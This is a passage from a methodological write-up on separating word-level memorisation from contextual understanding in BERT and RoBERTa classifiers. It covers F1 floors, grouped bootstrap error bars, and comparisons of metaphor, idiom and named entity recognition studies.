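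The human scores are imprecise. For each type of input, two annotators judged 100 examples each, with 50 in common, so each score is based on 150 different examples. By our calculation, the margin of error is about 7 points for the context-only and word-only scores and 5 for the full score. The differences between people and BERT on those two partial inputs could be due to chance, but the 16.9-point difference on full input is too large for that. Different people judged each type of input, and unlike BERT they had not trained on thousands of labelled examples, so the comparison does not measure only the ability to combine word and context.

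With the target word hidden, people scored 61% on WiC and BERT scored 65%. One reason people scored lower is that they can guess a different word that fits. For example, the correct answer for "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip" is that *breed* has different meanings. With *breed* hidden, an annotator guessed *type*, which means the same in both sentences, and answered "same". This answer is right for *type* but counts as an error because the answer key is for *breed*.

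Liu and colleagues examined 20 cases in which BERT matched the answer key on masked input but the annotator did not. In 11 of them, the annotator had guessed another valid word. For example, an annotator who saw "… the engine" and "He … the ball" guessed *hit*, although the hidden word was *kill*. When the researchers inserted the guessed words into the sentences, BERT kept its original answer in 7 of the 11 cases. It answered "different", for instance, whether it saw *breed*, a mask or the inserted word *type*. This suggests that BERT was judging mainly how different the two contexts were, although we can't tell from 11 hand-picked cases how often it does so.

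A low human score on masked sentences doesn't prove that the context is uninformative, because annotators may have made a good judgement about a different word. Liu and colleagues asked annotators which word they had in mind, which helps to tell such cases from poor judgements.

### Why F1 makes the comparison unreliable

These ratios rest on accuracy, for which the floor is easy to find. F1 has no such simple floor. Suppose that a share *p* of the items is positive and that a rule answers "yes" to a random share *q* of them without reading anything. Its precision is *p* and its recall is *q*, so its F1 is

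2*pq* / (*p* + *q*).

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, point out that this value rises with *q*, so the rule to beat is always answering "yes" (*q* = 1). That rule scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), the floor used so far. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, likewise prove that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

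When half the items are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.667, tossing a coin gives 0.5, and always answering "no" gives 0, although all three have an accuracy of 50%. The choice of floor can change the conclusion. If the full model has an F1 of 0.80 and the context-only model 0.70, the context ratio is 0.25 with always "yes" as the floor, 0.67 with the coin toss, and 0.88 with always "no". Kurtyigit and colleagues compare their scores for verb metaphors with the coin toss. Training a label-only model doesn't determine which floor to use, because on balanced data it could learn to always answer "yes" or always answer "no".

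A model that has learned something can still score below 0.667, so even 0.667 is not a true floor. A model with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45 has an F1 of 0.60, but its accuracy on balanced data is 70%, well above chance. Its F1 is low because it rarely answers "yes".

F1 can also stay the same while a model's answers change considerably. Here are invented results for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences:

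| | Full model | Context-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled "yes" | 63 | 84 |
| Negatives labelled "yes" | 5 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 72% |

Hiding the word did not lower F1, but the context-only model made 56 errors and the full model made 42. The context-only model found more positives because it answered "yes" much more often, and F1 does not count correct "no" answers. If the positive and negative labels were swapped, the same predictions would give F1 scores of 0.82 for the full model and 0.68 for the context-only model.

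Such shifts are common. Across Kurtyigit and colleagues' ten fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation was 0.009 for F1 but 0.034 for recall. Tuning the threshold can also cause them. A classifier usually outputs "yes" when its estimated probability passes a threshold, and Lipton and colleagues show that, if the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. The best threshold is thus 0.40 for a full model that can reach an F1 of 0.80, and 0.35 for a context-only model that can reach 0.70. An experimenter who tunes each model for F1 will therefore give the weaker one a lower threshold, so it will output "yes" at lower estimated probabilities.

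Accuracy avoids most of these problems on balanced data. Balanced accuracy is better when one label is more common. It is the average of the share of positives that the model labels "yes" and the share of negatives that it labels "no". Any rule that ignores the input has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of labels.

Neither measure shows whether a model has lost information or merely moved its threshold, so the experimenter also needs a threshold-free measure such as the area under the ROC curve. This area estimates the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and random scoring gives 0.5. It is particularly useful with test-time masking, where an unfamiliar mask can push all the model's probabilities up or down. It doesn't measure whether the model's actual answers are correct, so the experimenter should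 report it alongside accuracy.

Researchers who need F1 for comparison with earlier work should report precision and recall too. Flach and Kull offer a rescaled version of F1, (F1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × F1), where *p* is the proportion of positives in the test set. By our calculation, always answering "yes" scores exactly 0.5 on this scale for any *p*, which makes scores easier to compare across test sets.

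### Uncertainty from runs and words

Scores vary by chance with the fine-tuning run and the choice of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports standard deviations in test error between fine-tuning runs of 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Averaging five BERT-Large runs would reduce its standard deviation to about 1 point. Most of the variation for BERT-Base came from runs that happened to suit the particular test set. On unlimited test data, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large.

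Runs that agree on ordinary test data may still differ on held-out words. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times and found that models with similar test scores generalised very differently. It also cites earlier experiments on artificial tasks in which every run exceeded 99% on the ordinary test, while accuracy on one generalisation test ranged from near 0% to over 90%. A small spread on the ordinary test set therefore doesn't justify using a single run for the held-out test.

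Because sentences with the same target word are not independent, the margin of error depends on the number of words as well as the number of sentences. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses a standard formula for data in groups. If each group has *B* items, the variance of the average is larger than for independent items by a factor of about

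1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1),

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between groups. With 30 words, 20 sentences per word and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. By our calculation, the margin of error for an accuracy of 75% grows from 3.5 to 5.9 points, as if there were about 207 independent sentences instead of 600. Testing 60 words with 10 sentences each would reduce the margin to 4.8 points. It is therefore usually better to add words than to add sentences per word.

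The correction can be large in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors that allow for grouping were 3.05 times as large as those that ignore it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction may not change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

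The bootstrap is a practical way to make the correction. The experimenter repeatedly samples the test words at random with replacement, keeps all the sentences for each drawn word, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of these scores form a confidence interval. This also works for F1, which has no simple formula for its standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample groups this way and estimate how many items are needed to detect a given gap.

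With few words, this interval can be too narrow. In Anglin's simulations with 20 groups of about 30 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, even after a correction for small samples. Also drawing items at random within each drawn group raised this to 94.7%. For F1, the small-sample correction adds an artificial group containing one correct "yes", one wrong "yes", one correct "no" and one wrong "no".

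The experimenter should resample runs and words together. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show why with an experiment on gender bias. They compared two ways of training BERT on text with swapped gendered pronouns, using 25 pretraining runs and 60 occupation words. Pretraining on this text from the start seemed to reduce bias more than adding it at the end. The *p*-value, here the share of resamples in which the difference pointed the other way, was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the words. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the apparent benefit could easily have been chance.

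### Testing the difference between gaps

To detect memorisation, an experimenter often wants to know whether hiding the word hurts more on exposed words than on held-out words. The quantity to test is

*D* = (*F*ᴇ − *C*ᴇ) − (*F*ʜ − *C*ʜ),

where *F* and *C* are again the full and context-only scores, and the small letters stand for exposed and held-out words. If remembered labels help the full model, *D* should be positive.

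Testing the two drops separately, rather than testing the difference between them (*D*), is a common mistake. Suppose accuracy falls by 8 points on exposed words and by 3 on held-out words, each with a standard error of 3 points. The first drop is statistically significant and the second is not, but this doesn't show that accuracy fell only on exposed words. *D* is 5 points, and if the two drops are independent, its standard error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

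The full and context-only models label the same sentences, so the experimenter should keep each sentence's two answers together when resampling. Miller recommends this pairing because the same items tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the drop (our calculation). With test-time masking, both scores also come from the same fine-tuned model, so each resample should use the same runs for both. With masked retraining, the two scores come from separate runs, so the experimenter should resample each set of runs separately.

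Exposed and held-out words are usually different words, so the experimenter has to resample each set independently, and both sets contribute to the uncertainty in *D*. In the crossed design, each word is held out from one model and exposed to another, so the experimenter can instead calculate *D* for each word and resample those values.

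## Two tests of one metaphor corpus

Kurtyigit and colleagues used all three tests on the verbs of the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus and concluded that the models rely mostly on context. Three years earlier, another group had trained BERT on the same verbs and found that the verb alone was about as informative as the rest of the sentence. The two papers report different measures, and their results are closer when put on a common scale.

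### RoBERTa on exposed and held-out verbs

Kurtyigit and colleagues held out all examples of 30 verbs when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, then tested the model on 600 sentences with those verbs and 300 with 30 verbs it had seen in fine-tuning. They masked the verb only at test time, and their word-only classifier was a logistic regression on input embeddings. The main results come from one run, with a seed that gave the median F1 in ten runs on the full data.

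The last two columns of the table are our calculation.

| Test | Verbs | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 floor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | exposed | 0.864 | 0.776 | 0.817 | 0.66 | 249 of 300 (83.0%) |
| Full model | held-out | 0.811 | 0.573 | 0.672 | 0.67 | 432 of 600 (72.0%) |
| Context-only | exposed | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.66 | 225 of 300 (75.0%) |
| Context-only | held-out | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.681 | 0.67 | 417 of 600 (69.5%) |
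| Word-only | exposed | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 189 of 300 (63.0%) |
| Word-only | held-out | 0.533 | 0.570 | 0.551 | 0.67 | 321 of 600 (53.5%) |

Kurtyigit and colleagues compare the F1 scores with 0.5, the score expected from tossing a coin. By that standard, the full model does well even on held-out verbs, and equally well when the verb is hidden. The word-only classifier is close to chance on held-out verbs. Hiding the verb lowers the full model's score on exposed verbs towards its score on held-out ones. They conclude that the model has learned contextual patterns that carry over to new verbs, and that it gets a boost from a verb's identity if the verb was in the training data.

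The coin toss is too lenient a baseline, and the rule that always answers "metaphorical" is a misleading one because the full model gives that answer much less often. On held-out verbs, the model scores 0.672 and the rule 0.667, which makes the model seem to have learned almost nothing that applies to those verbs.

Accuracy gives a clearer answer, and we can calculate it from precision and recall. The held-out set has 300 metaphorical and 300 literal sentences. A recall of 0.573 means the model found 172 of the metaphors. A precision of 0.811 means it labelled 212 sentences metaphorical, 40 of them wrongly. It therefore labelled the other 260 literal sentences correctly, which brings the total to 432 correct labels, or 72%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about 4 points, or 6 if we allow for sentences that share a verb. The model has clearly learned something that applies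 to verbs it has no labels for.

Memory cannot explain all of the full model's success on exposed verbs either. Recalling each verb's usual label would give the right answer for only 69% of these sentences, whereas the model gets 83% right.

### How much masking narrows the gap

Hiding the verb halves the accuracy gap between exposed and held-out verbs, from 11 points to 5.5. The test sets are too small to establish Kurtyigit and colleagues' claim that the gap largely disappears. If the sentences were independent, the margin of error would be about 5.6 points for the full model's gap and 6.1 for the context-only gap. If a tenth of the variation in correctness comes from differences between verbs, the margins grow to 8.5 and 9.2 points (our calculation).

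The full model's advantage on exposed verbs is therefore probably real. The gap that remains after masking could be due to chance, or it could be real, because the encoder may guess an exposed verb from its context and apply the label it remembers. The narrowing is also uncertain, since the two gaps differ by 5.5 points, with a margin of about 6 if the sentences are independent and the full and context-only answers correlate at 0.5.

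Liu and colleagues defined context and word ratios that also summarise these results. With accuracy as the score and 50% as the floor, the context ratio is 0.76 for exposed verbs and 0.89 for held-out verbs. The word ratio is 0.39 for exposed verbs and 0.16 for held-out verbs, where the word-only classifier's lead over chance is within the margin of error. With F1 and its floor instead, the context ratio for held-out verbs is nearly 3, because the full model's F1 is only 0.005 above the floor. These ratios differ slightly in meaning from those of Liu and colleagues, who retrained their models on partial input.

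The effect of exposure depends on whether a sentence is metaphorical or literal. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the model labelled correctly (our calculation).

| Test | Metaphorical, exposed | Metaphorical, held-out | Literal, exposed | Literal, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.6 | 57.3 | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Context-only | 74.8 | 65.0 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Word-only | 83.7 | 57.0 | 43.1 | 50.0 |

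The full model handles literal sentences about equally well for both groups of verbs. It does worse on held-out verbs almost entirely because it misses more metaphors. It labelled only 35% of the held-out sentences metaphorical, although half of them are. Metaphors made up 26% of the training data, but Kurtyigit and colleagues weighted metaphorical examples three times as heavily as literal ones, which roughly balances the two labels. The model seems to under-predict metaphors for unfamiliar verbs in particular.

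Caution explains only part of the gap. If the model's scores for literal and metaphorical sentences follow two normal curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise its accuracy on held-out verbs from 72% to about 74% and leave its accuracy on exposed verbs at about 83% (our calculation). The model would still be about 9 points less accurate on held-out verbs.

Hiding the verb makes the model answer "metaphorical" more often. On held-out verbs, it finds 23 more metaphors but mislabels 38 more literal sentences. F1 rises only slightly despite this large change in the model's answers, and accuracy falls by 2.5 points. A fall of this size could be chance, so the data are compatible with the claim that context alone matches the full model on these verbs.

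### Frequent verbs and rare words

The correlation between a verb's frequency in English and its F1 was 0.420 for exposed verbs (*p* = 0.021) and −0.127 for held-out verbs (*p* = 0.504). Kurtyigit and colleagues suggest that frequent verbs are easier to learn during fine-tuning, and that familiarity from pretraining does not drive performance on new verbs.

With only 30 verbs, the second correlation is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.25 (our calculation). F1 is also a poor way to compare verbs. A model that always answered "metaphorical" would have an F1 of 0.95 on *break*, which is metaphorical in 18 of its 20 test sentences, and 0.18 on *expect*, which is metaphorical in two. A verb's F1 therefore depends heavily on how often it is metaphorical, which could create or hide a correlation with frequency. Correlating frequency with each verb's accuracy would reduce the problem.

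The chosen verbs are all fairly common, but earlier work on the corpus suggests that unusual words are harder for models. Neidlein and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of each metaphor's novelty. Their BERT model found just under 60% of the 828 metaphors with a novelty score above 0.2, and over 70% of the 2,876 with a lower score. They suggested that the models mostly learn the conventional senses of particular words.

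The novelty ratings partly measure how rare a word is. In *When is a Metaphor Actually Novel*, Reimann and Scheffler (2024) therefore checked 1,160 metaphors from the corpus against a dictionary and counted a metaphor as novel only if the dictionary did not list its meaning. DeepMet, a detector built on RoBERTa, found 74.5% of all metaphors in the test set, 63.1% of those novel by the dictionary test and 59.6% of those with high novelty ratings. All six systems tested did better on the metaphors novel by the dictionary test than on the highly rated ones, although the two groups had only 103 and 151 test items.

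Reimann and Scheffler suggest that rare words may cause more trouble than new meanings, partly because of how the tokeniser splits them. Every system missed a metaphorical use of *wriggling*, which the tokeniser splits into *w*, *rig* and *gling*, but all of them recognised one of *drunkenly*, which it splits into *drunken* and *ly*. These are only examples, but they illustrate a difficulty that a hold-out experiment with common verbs cannot detect.

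### Neighbours among the contextual vectors

In their last analysis, Kurtyigit and colleagues examined the vectors that the classification layer receives. For each test sentence, they found the ten training examples with the most similar contextual vectors. They measured purity, the share of those neighbours with the same label as the test sentence, and the F1 of a classifier that predicts the label from the neighbours.

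| Test | Verbs | Purity | F1 from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | exposed | 0.789 | 0.788 |
| Full model | held-out | 0.690 | 0.637 |
| Context-only | exposed | 0.638 | 0.505 |
| Context-only | held-out | 0.624 | 0.544 |

The test sets are balanced, so random neighbours would give a purity of about 0.5 (our calculation). The vectors for held-out verbs are therefore partly grouped by label, even when the verb is hidden. Kurtyigit and colleagues take this as evidence that contextual cues give the vectors a shared structure and that the verb's identity makes that structure clearer.

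Hiding a held-out verb reduces purity from 0.690 to 0.624, which removes about a third of its lead over chance. This fits poorly with the claim that context alone is enough for held-out verbs, since seeing the verb helps to group the vectors even when the model has no labels for it. The mask itself may account for some of the loss, because fine-tuning never trained the model to separate the labels at masked positions.

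The higher purity for exposed verbs is also hard to interpret. The nearest neighbours of a sentence with *face* may be other sentences with *face*, most of which are metaphorical in the training data, while a sentence with a held-out verb has no such neighbours. Counting only neighbours with a different verb would show how much of the structure does not depend on the verb.

The F1 scores from neighbours are lower than the purity suggests because about three quarters of the training examples are literal. A sentence whose vector gives little indication of its label will usually have mostly literal neighbours, so the classifier rarely labels it "metaphorical". This lowers F1 even if the neighbours still contain some information about the label.

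### Different documents and a single run

The exposed and held-out verbs differ in the documents their sentences come from as well as in exposure. *A Report on the 2020 VUA and TOEFL Metaphor Detection Shared Task* (Leong, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers divided the corpus by text, with 90 texts for training and 27 for testing. The held-out sentences come from the training texts and the exposed ones from the test texts, so adding more sentences would not fix the comparison.

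The leak of held-out test sentences into fine-tuning can only make the gap look smaller. But the test texts may also be easier or harder than the training texts, which could widen or narrow the gap. To check this, the experimenter could compare the validation set's exposed verbs, which come from the training texts, with held-out verbs from the same texts.

Unfamiliar masks may have lowered the context-only scores, and another run might have given different results on held-out verbs. The model is also weaker than some earlier ones. Its F1 on the ordinary verb test was 0.716 before the 30 verbs were removed. Leong and colleagues reported 0.756 for a plain fine-tuned BERT, trained on all content words because this worked better than training on verbs alone. DeepMet, which won the competition, reached 0.804. Kurtyigit and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model because many metaphor detectors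 are built on RoBERTa. They list using only one encoder and only English verbs among their limitations. They also did not identify which parts of the context the model used.

### BERT retrained on the same verbs

In *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) fine-tuned separate BERT models on full sentences, on sentences with the target masked, and on the target alone. For the VU Amsterdam verbs, they made one random split and one lexical split, each with about 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

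They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for metaphorical and literal examples, multiplied by 100. A rule that ignores the sentence can score at most about 50, by answering "metaphorical" as often as metaphors occur (our calculation). Unlike with ordinary F1, this maximum is the same for any mix of labels.

| Split | Full sentence | Target masked | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.8 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
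| Lexical | 73.8 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

With the random split, the verb alone is about as useful as the context alone (the word ratio is 0.62 and the context ratio 0.64), and both are much less useful than the full sentence. With the lexical split, the word ratio is 0.52 and the context ratio 0.75 (our calculation). A new verb alone still predicts the label to some extent, which seems to contradict Kurtyigit and colleagues' conclusion that verb-level information does not generalise.

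Macro-F1 and ordinary F1 are not comparable, so we converted both sets of results to balanced accuracy. Boisson and colleagues give enough detail in an appendix to do this.

| Test | Kurtyigit: exposed | Boisson: random split | Kurtyigit: held-out | Boisson: lexical split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.9 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| Context-only | 75.0 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| Word-only | 63.4 | 70.1 | 53.5 | 62.4 |

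In both studies, the full model's accuracy is about 82% or 83% when the verbs are mostly familiar and falls by 8 to 11 points when they are new. Hiding the verb also lowers accuracy by about 5 points more for familiar verbs than for new ones in both studies, as one would expect if remembered labels help the full model. Boisson and colleagues' test sets are much larger, with about 4,600 examples in the random split, but their comparison is also between different test sentences.

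The studies disagree mainly on the word-only scores. Boisson and colleagues' scores are 7 points higher for familiar verbs and 9 points higher for new ones. Nobody has tested why, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

Sampling probably explains some of the difference for familiar verbs. A third of Kurtyigit and colleagues' verbs are metaphorical about half the time, and a classifier that sees only the verb can do little better than chance on these. Even recalling every exposed verb's usual label would give only 69%, which is below the 70.1% that Boisson and colleagues' model reached on a natural sample.

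For new verbs, the type of classifier may matter more. Kurtyigit and colleagues used a logistic regression on fixed embeddings, while Boisson and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT on bare words. Fine-tuning can find patterns that the regression misses. Boisson and colleagues may also have used a less strict lexical split. They describe it in terms of target words and do not mention lemmas, so *broke* may have been in the training set and *breaks* in the test set.

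Retraining should have raised Boisson and colleagues' context-only scores, because their models had learned to work with masks, but the scores are 2 to 5 points lower than Kurtyigit and colleagues'. BERT is an older encoder than RoBERTa, and the natural sample may contain less informative sentences. These differences may have outweighed the benefit of retraining. The comparison gives no sign that unfamiliar masks greatly lowered Kurtyigit and colleagues' scores, but it is too indirect to rule this out.

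To separate these explanations, an experimenter could fine-tune one RoBERTa on masked sentences and another on bare verbs, both taken from Kurtyigit and colleagues' filtered training data, and test both models on the same 900 sentences. If the bare-verb score on the held-out set rose well above 53.5%, the logistic regression had missed information that the verbs contain. If the score stayed near 53.5%, the sampling or the lexical split would be the more likely explanation.

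### How sampling changes the answer

Boisson and colleagues applied their three models to more than twenty datasets. The table shows a selection, including four samples from the VU Amsterdam corpus. Each cell gives the macro-F1 for the full input, the masked input and the target alone.

| Dataset | Examples | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU Amsterdam, verbs | 23,113 | 82.8, 70.9, 70.2 | 73.8, 67.9, 62.3 |
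| VU Amsterdam, all content words | 94,807 | 85.1, 68.2, 75.3 | 78.5, 69.3, 66.7 |
| VU Amsterdam, sample from a study of novelty | 14,820 | 75.5, 62.8, 77.4 | 74.0, 58.6, 74.4 |
| VU Amsterdam, matched literal examples | 39,223 | 85.4, 75.9, 63.3 | 82.0, 72.4, 64.5 |
| TroFi | 3,737 | 88.3, 84.3, 70.2 | 81.2, 77.3, 55.8 |
| LCC, metaphors from several word classes | 7,343 | 86.1, 73.2, 79.8 | 84.5, 71.8, 78.5 |
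| Adjective–noun pairs | 8,591 | 98.3, 95.3, 65.0 | 95.0, 94.0, 43.6 |
| Sentences written in pairs for experiments | 280 | 83.8, 82.6, 41.9 | 86.0, 82.1, 47.1 |
| Sentences in triples with substituted verbs | 468 | 64.5, 40.0, 70.7 | 59.9, 38.8, 70.1 |

The four samples from one corpus differ greatly in how much the target word appears to matter. In the sample from the study of novelty, models do slightly better with the word alone than with the full sentence. This holds even with the lexical split, so memory for particular words is unlikely to explain it. The metaphorical and literal examples may instead contain different kinds of words.

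To avoid this, Boisson and colleagues took the literal examples in their sample, wherever possible, from expressions that also occur as metaphors in the corpus, and otherwise matched them by lemma or part of speech. A model given only the word then scores just 63.3, and the full model beats the better partial model by almost 10 points with either split. Hiding the target lowers the score by the same 9 or 10 points whether or not the word is new. When a word's usual label is less informative, remembering that label gives the full model little advantage.

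They conclude that shortcuts arise in artificially constructed datasets and that careful sampling from a fully annotated corpus reduces them. The sample from the study of novelty shows that the choice of literal examples also matters, even when the examples come from such a corpus.

The smaller datasets show that the way a dataset is built can decide a test's result in advance. In the paired sentences, each verb appears once literally and once metaphorically. When a random split puts the literal sentence in training and the metaphorical one in the test set, a classifier that remembers the verb's label gets the test sentence wrong. Memorising therefore makes predictions worse on such a dataset, and the word-only model was right only 42.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

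The three sentences in each triple share the same context but have different verbs, and exactly two are metaphorical, so the context cannot show which one is literal. With a random split, the masked model labelled every sentence "metaphorical", which gives a macro-F1 of 40. A context-only score at or below the floor on this dataset does not show whether a model can use context, because the dataset's designers removed the useful information from the context.

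The adjective–noun pairs have the opposite problem. In a phrase such as "dark age", the noun is the only context for the adjective, and a model given only the noun reaches a macro-F1 of 95.3. It still reached 94.8 when Boisson and colleagues split the data so that the test nouns were new, so remembered labels for particular nouns don't explain the result. A likely explanation is that abstract nouns mostly occur in the metaphorical pairs and concrete nouns in the literal ones, which lets a model classify new pairs by judging the noun without comparing it with the adjective. Levy and colleagues had found the same kind of shortcut with category words such as *animal*.

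### Idioms and remembered expressions

An expression such as "rock the boat" can be meant literally or idiomatically, and a model has to decide which. Boisson and colleagues used the same method on eight idiom datasets, either hiding the whole expression or showing only the expression. The full model's macro-F1 fell by 7 to 21 points when the test expressions were new, compared with 1 to 9 points for the four VU Amsterdam samples.

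| Idiom dataset | Examples | Random split: full, masked, expression alone | Lexical split: full, masked, expression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDIX | 5,519 | 93.8, 84.5, 85.2 | 75.3, 73.8, 62.4 |
| VNC | 2,568 | 93.9, 79.1, 90.0 | 76.6, 69.1, 63.3 |
| MAGPIE | 48,395 | 94.8, 81.2, 91.1 | 87.7, 78.4, 79.9 |
| PIE | 3,025 | 94.9, 86.2, 94.3 | 87.1, 74.5, 87.5 |

On IDIX, hiding the expression lowered the score by 9.3 points if the model had trained on that expression and by only 1.5 if it was new. Kurtyigit and colleagues found the same pattern for verbs. In seven of the eight idiom datasets, hiding the expression lowered the score less when it was new. The exception is PIE, where the model did as well with the expression alone as with the full sentence, even when the expression was new, so some general property of the expressions must predict the label.

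The evidence is stronger for most of these datasets than for the VU Amsterdam verbs, because Boisson and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on them. This method divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Every example is therefore tested under both splits, so differences in difficulty between words largely cancel out. They used single splits for MAGPIE and the VU Amsterdam samples because of the size of those datasets.

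Models need to memorise idioms to some extent, because nobody can work out from the words alone that "kick the bucket" means to die. But memorisation becomes a problem when the writer means the words literally. *IdiomX* (2026), a newer benchmark on which RoBERTa was the best idiom detector, gives the example "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside", which was wrongly labelled "idiomatic". The paper lists a bias towards memorised idioms among the remaining problems, but one example cannot show how common such errors are.

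### Testing every sentence with and without exposure

Uduehi and Bunescu (2023), in *An Expectation-Realization Model for Metaphor Detection*, also tested models on unseen words. They divided each dataset into ten parts and tested on each in turn, first with a random division and then with one in which no target lemma occurred in more than one part. Both conditions used the same sentences, and they averaged the results over five seeds.

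Their model is designed to compare a word with its context. It runs RoBERTa once on the sentence with the target masked, to estimate the meaning a reader would expect from the context, and once with the target visible. Another layer compares the two results. For comparison, they also tested MelBERT, another metaphor detector, and a version of their model that uses only the run with the target visible. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

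| Model | LCC: random | LCC: new lemmas | TroFi: random | TroFi: new lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked and visible target | 85.5 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 63.0 |
| Visible target only | 85.0 | 81.6 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| MelBERT | 84.9 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 62.7 |

All three models lost a little over 3 points on LCC and 8 to 9 on TroFi. Uduehi and Bunescu attribute the losses to memorisation and the larger loss on TroFi to its small vocabulary. TroFi has only 50 verbs, so a model has about 45 to learn from in each round. The loss on TroFi may also reflect how little a model can learn about metaphor in general from so few verbs, even if it does not rely on remembered labels.

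On new TroFi verbs, the F1 of 63.0 is barely above the floor of 60.6, but accuracy is about 64%, compared with 56.5% for always answering "literal" (our calculation). Boisson and colleagues report much higher scores on TroFi, but the absolute scores are not comparable because their version of the data is 57% metaphorical and this one is 43.5%. Their scores fall by a similar amount on new verbs, 7 points of macro-F1.

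Uduehi and Bunescu also tested their models on 237 unconventional metaphors from LCC, all phrases with fewer than 25 Google results, and on randomly chosen literal examples. Their model's F1 was 91.8, higher than on the dataset as a whole. By contrast, Neidlein and colleagues found that novel metaphors are harder. But the models in Uduehi and Bunescu's test could have trained on the same target words in other phrases, and an unusual phrase is a different challenge from an unfamiliar word. Giving the model a separate view of the masked context made little difference for unfamiliar words, since it lost as much accuracy on new lemmas as the simpler models did.

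## Names: entity recognition and relation extraction

A name on its own is a much better guide to its type than a verb on its own is to whether the writer meant it metaphorically, since *Nicholas* is usually a person and *Belgium* usually a place. In named entity recognition, a model labels each word as an ordinary word or as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or something else. In relation extraction, a model identifies how two names marked in a sentence are related, for example that one founded the other. A model can do fairly well at both tasks from the names alone.

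### BERT with the names hidden

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a large BERT on full sentences. At test time, they replaced each word in turn with a previously unused vocabulary token. The word-only scores come from a separate BERT fine-tuned on single words. CoNLL and MUC-6 are news datasets with their own training data, while the Wikipedia test uses the models trained on CoNLL. We calculated the ratios in the last two columns using Liu and colleagues' formulas.

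| Test set | F1: full | F1: word-only | F1: context-only | Word ratio | Context ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 75.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| MUC-6 | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

F1 is a safer basis for these ratios than it was for metaphor, because the choice of floor makes little difference. Most words are not names, so a rule that gives every word the most common name type gets an F1 of only 9 to 11. The two ratios add up to well over 1 on all three test sets, which suggests that the word and the context often provide the same information.

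The context-only score on CoNLL is low because BERT mistakes many ordinary words for names when the words are hidden. With the full sentence, it makes this error on fewer than 1% of ordinary words on CoNLL and MUC-6, and about 2% on Wikipedia. With the word hidden, the rate rises to about 16% on CoNLL and 20% on Wikipedia, but only 3% on MUC-6, where BERT had different training data (our calculation). Some of these errors are reasonable, because a name would fit in many places where the writer used an ordinary noun. Others may be caused by the unfamiliar token that replaces the hidden word.

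Agarwal and colleagues also scored the models on finding names, regardless of the type they assigned. From these scores, we calculated how often a model chose the right type for the names it found. Each cell gives the results for CoNLL, Wikipedia and MUC-6.

| Input | F1 for finding names | Right type, among names found |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 97.7, 88.1, 97.7 | 95%, 85%, 99% |
| Word only | 95.1, 87.6, 91.5 | 84%, 66%, 84% |
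| Context only | 60.1, 62.7, 75.5 | 86%, 83%, 97% |

The word's main advantage is in finding names. English names usually start with a capital letter, and this version of BERT distinguishes capitals, so it can find many names without having memorised them. The context was at least as useful as the word for choosing a name's type. This comparison is rough because the models found different names, and the context-only model may have found those in the most informative sentences. That is less of a concern on Wikipedia, where the context-only model found 91.5% of the names and the word-only model found 82.8%.

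### Shared names and corpus habits

About 65% of the name tokens in the CoNLL test set also occur in the CoNLL training data, compared with 42% of those in the Wikipedia test set. Word-only BERT scored 22 F1 points lower on the Wikipedia test than on the CoNLL test, and a lookup table of usual labels scored 28 points lower, but context-only BERT scored about the same on both. One would expect these results if familiar names had raised the word-only scores, though Wikipedia also differs from news in other ways.

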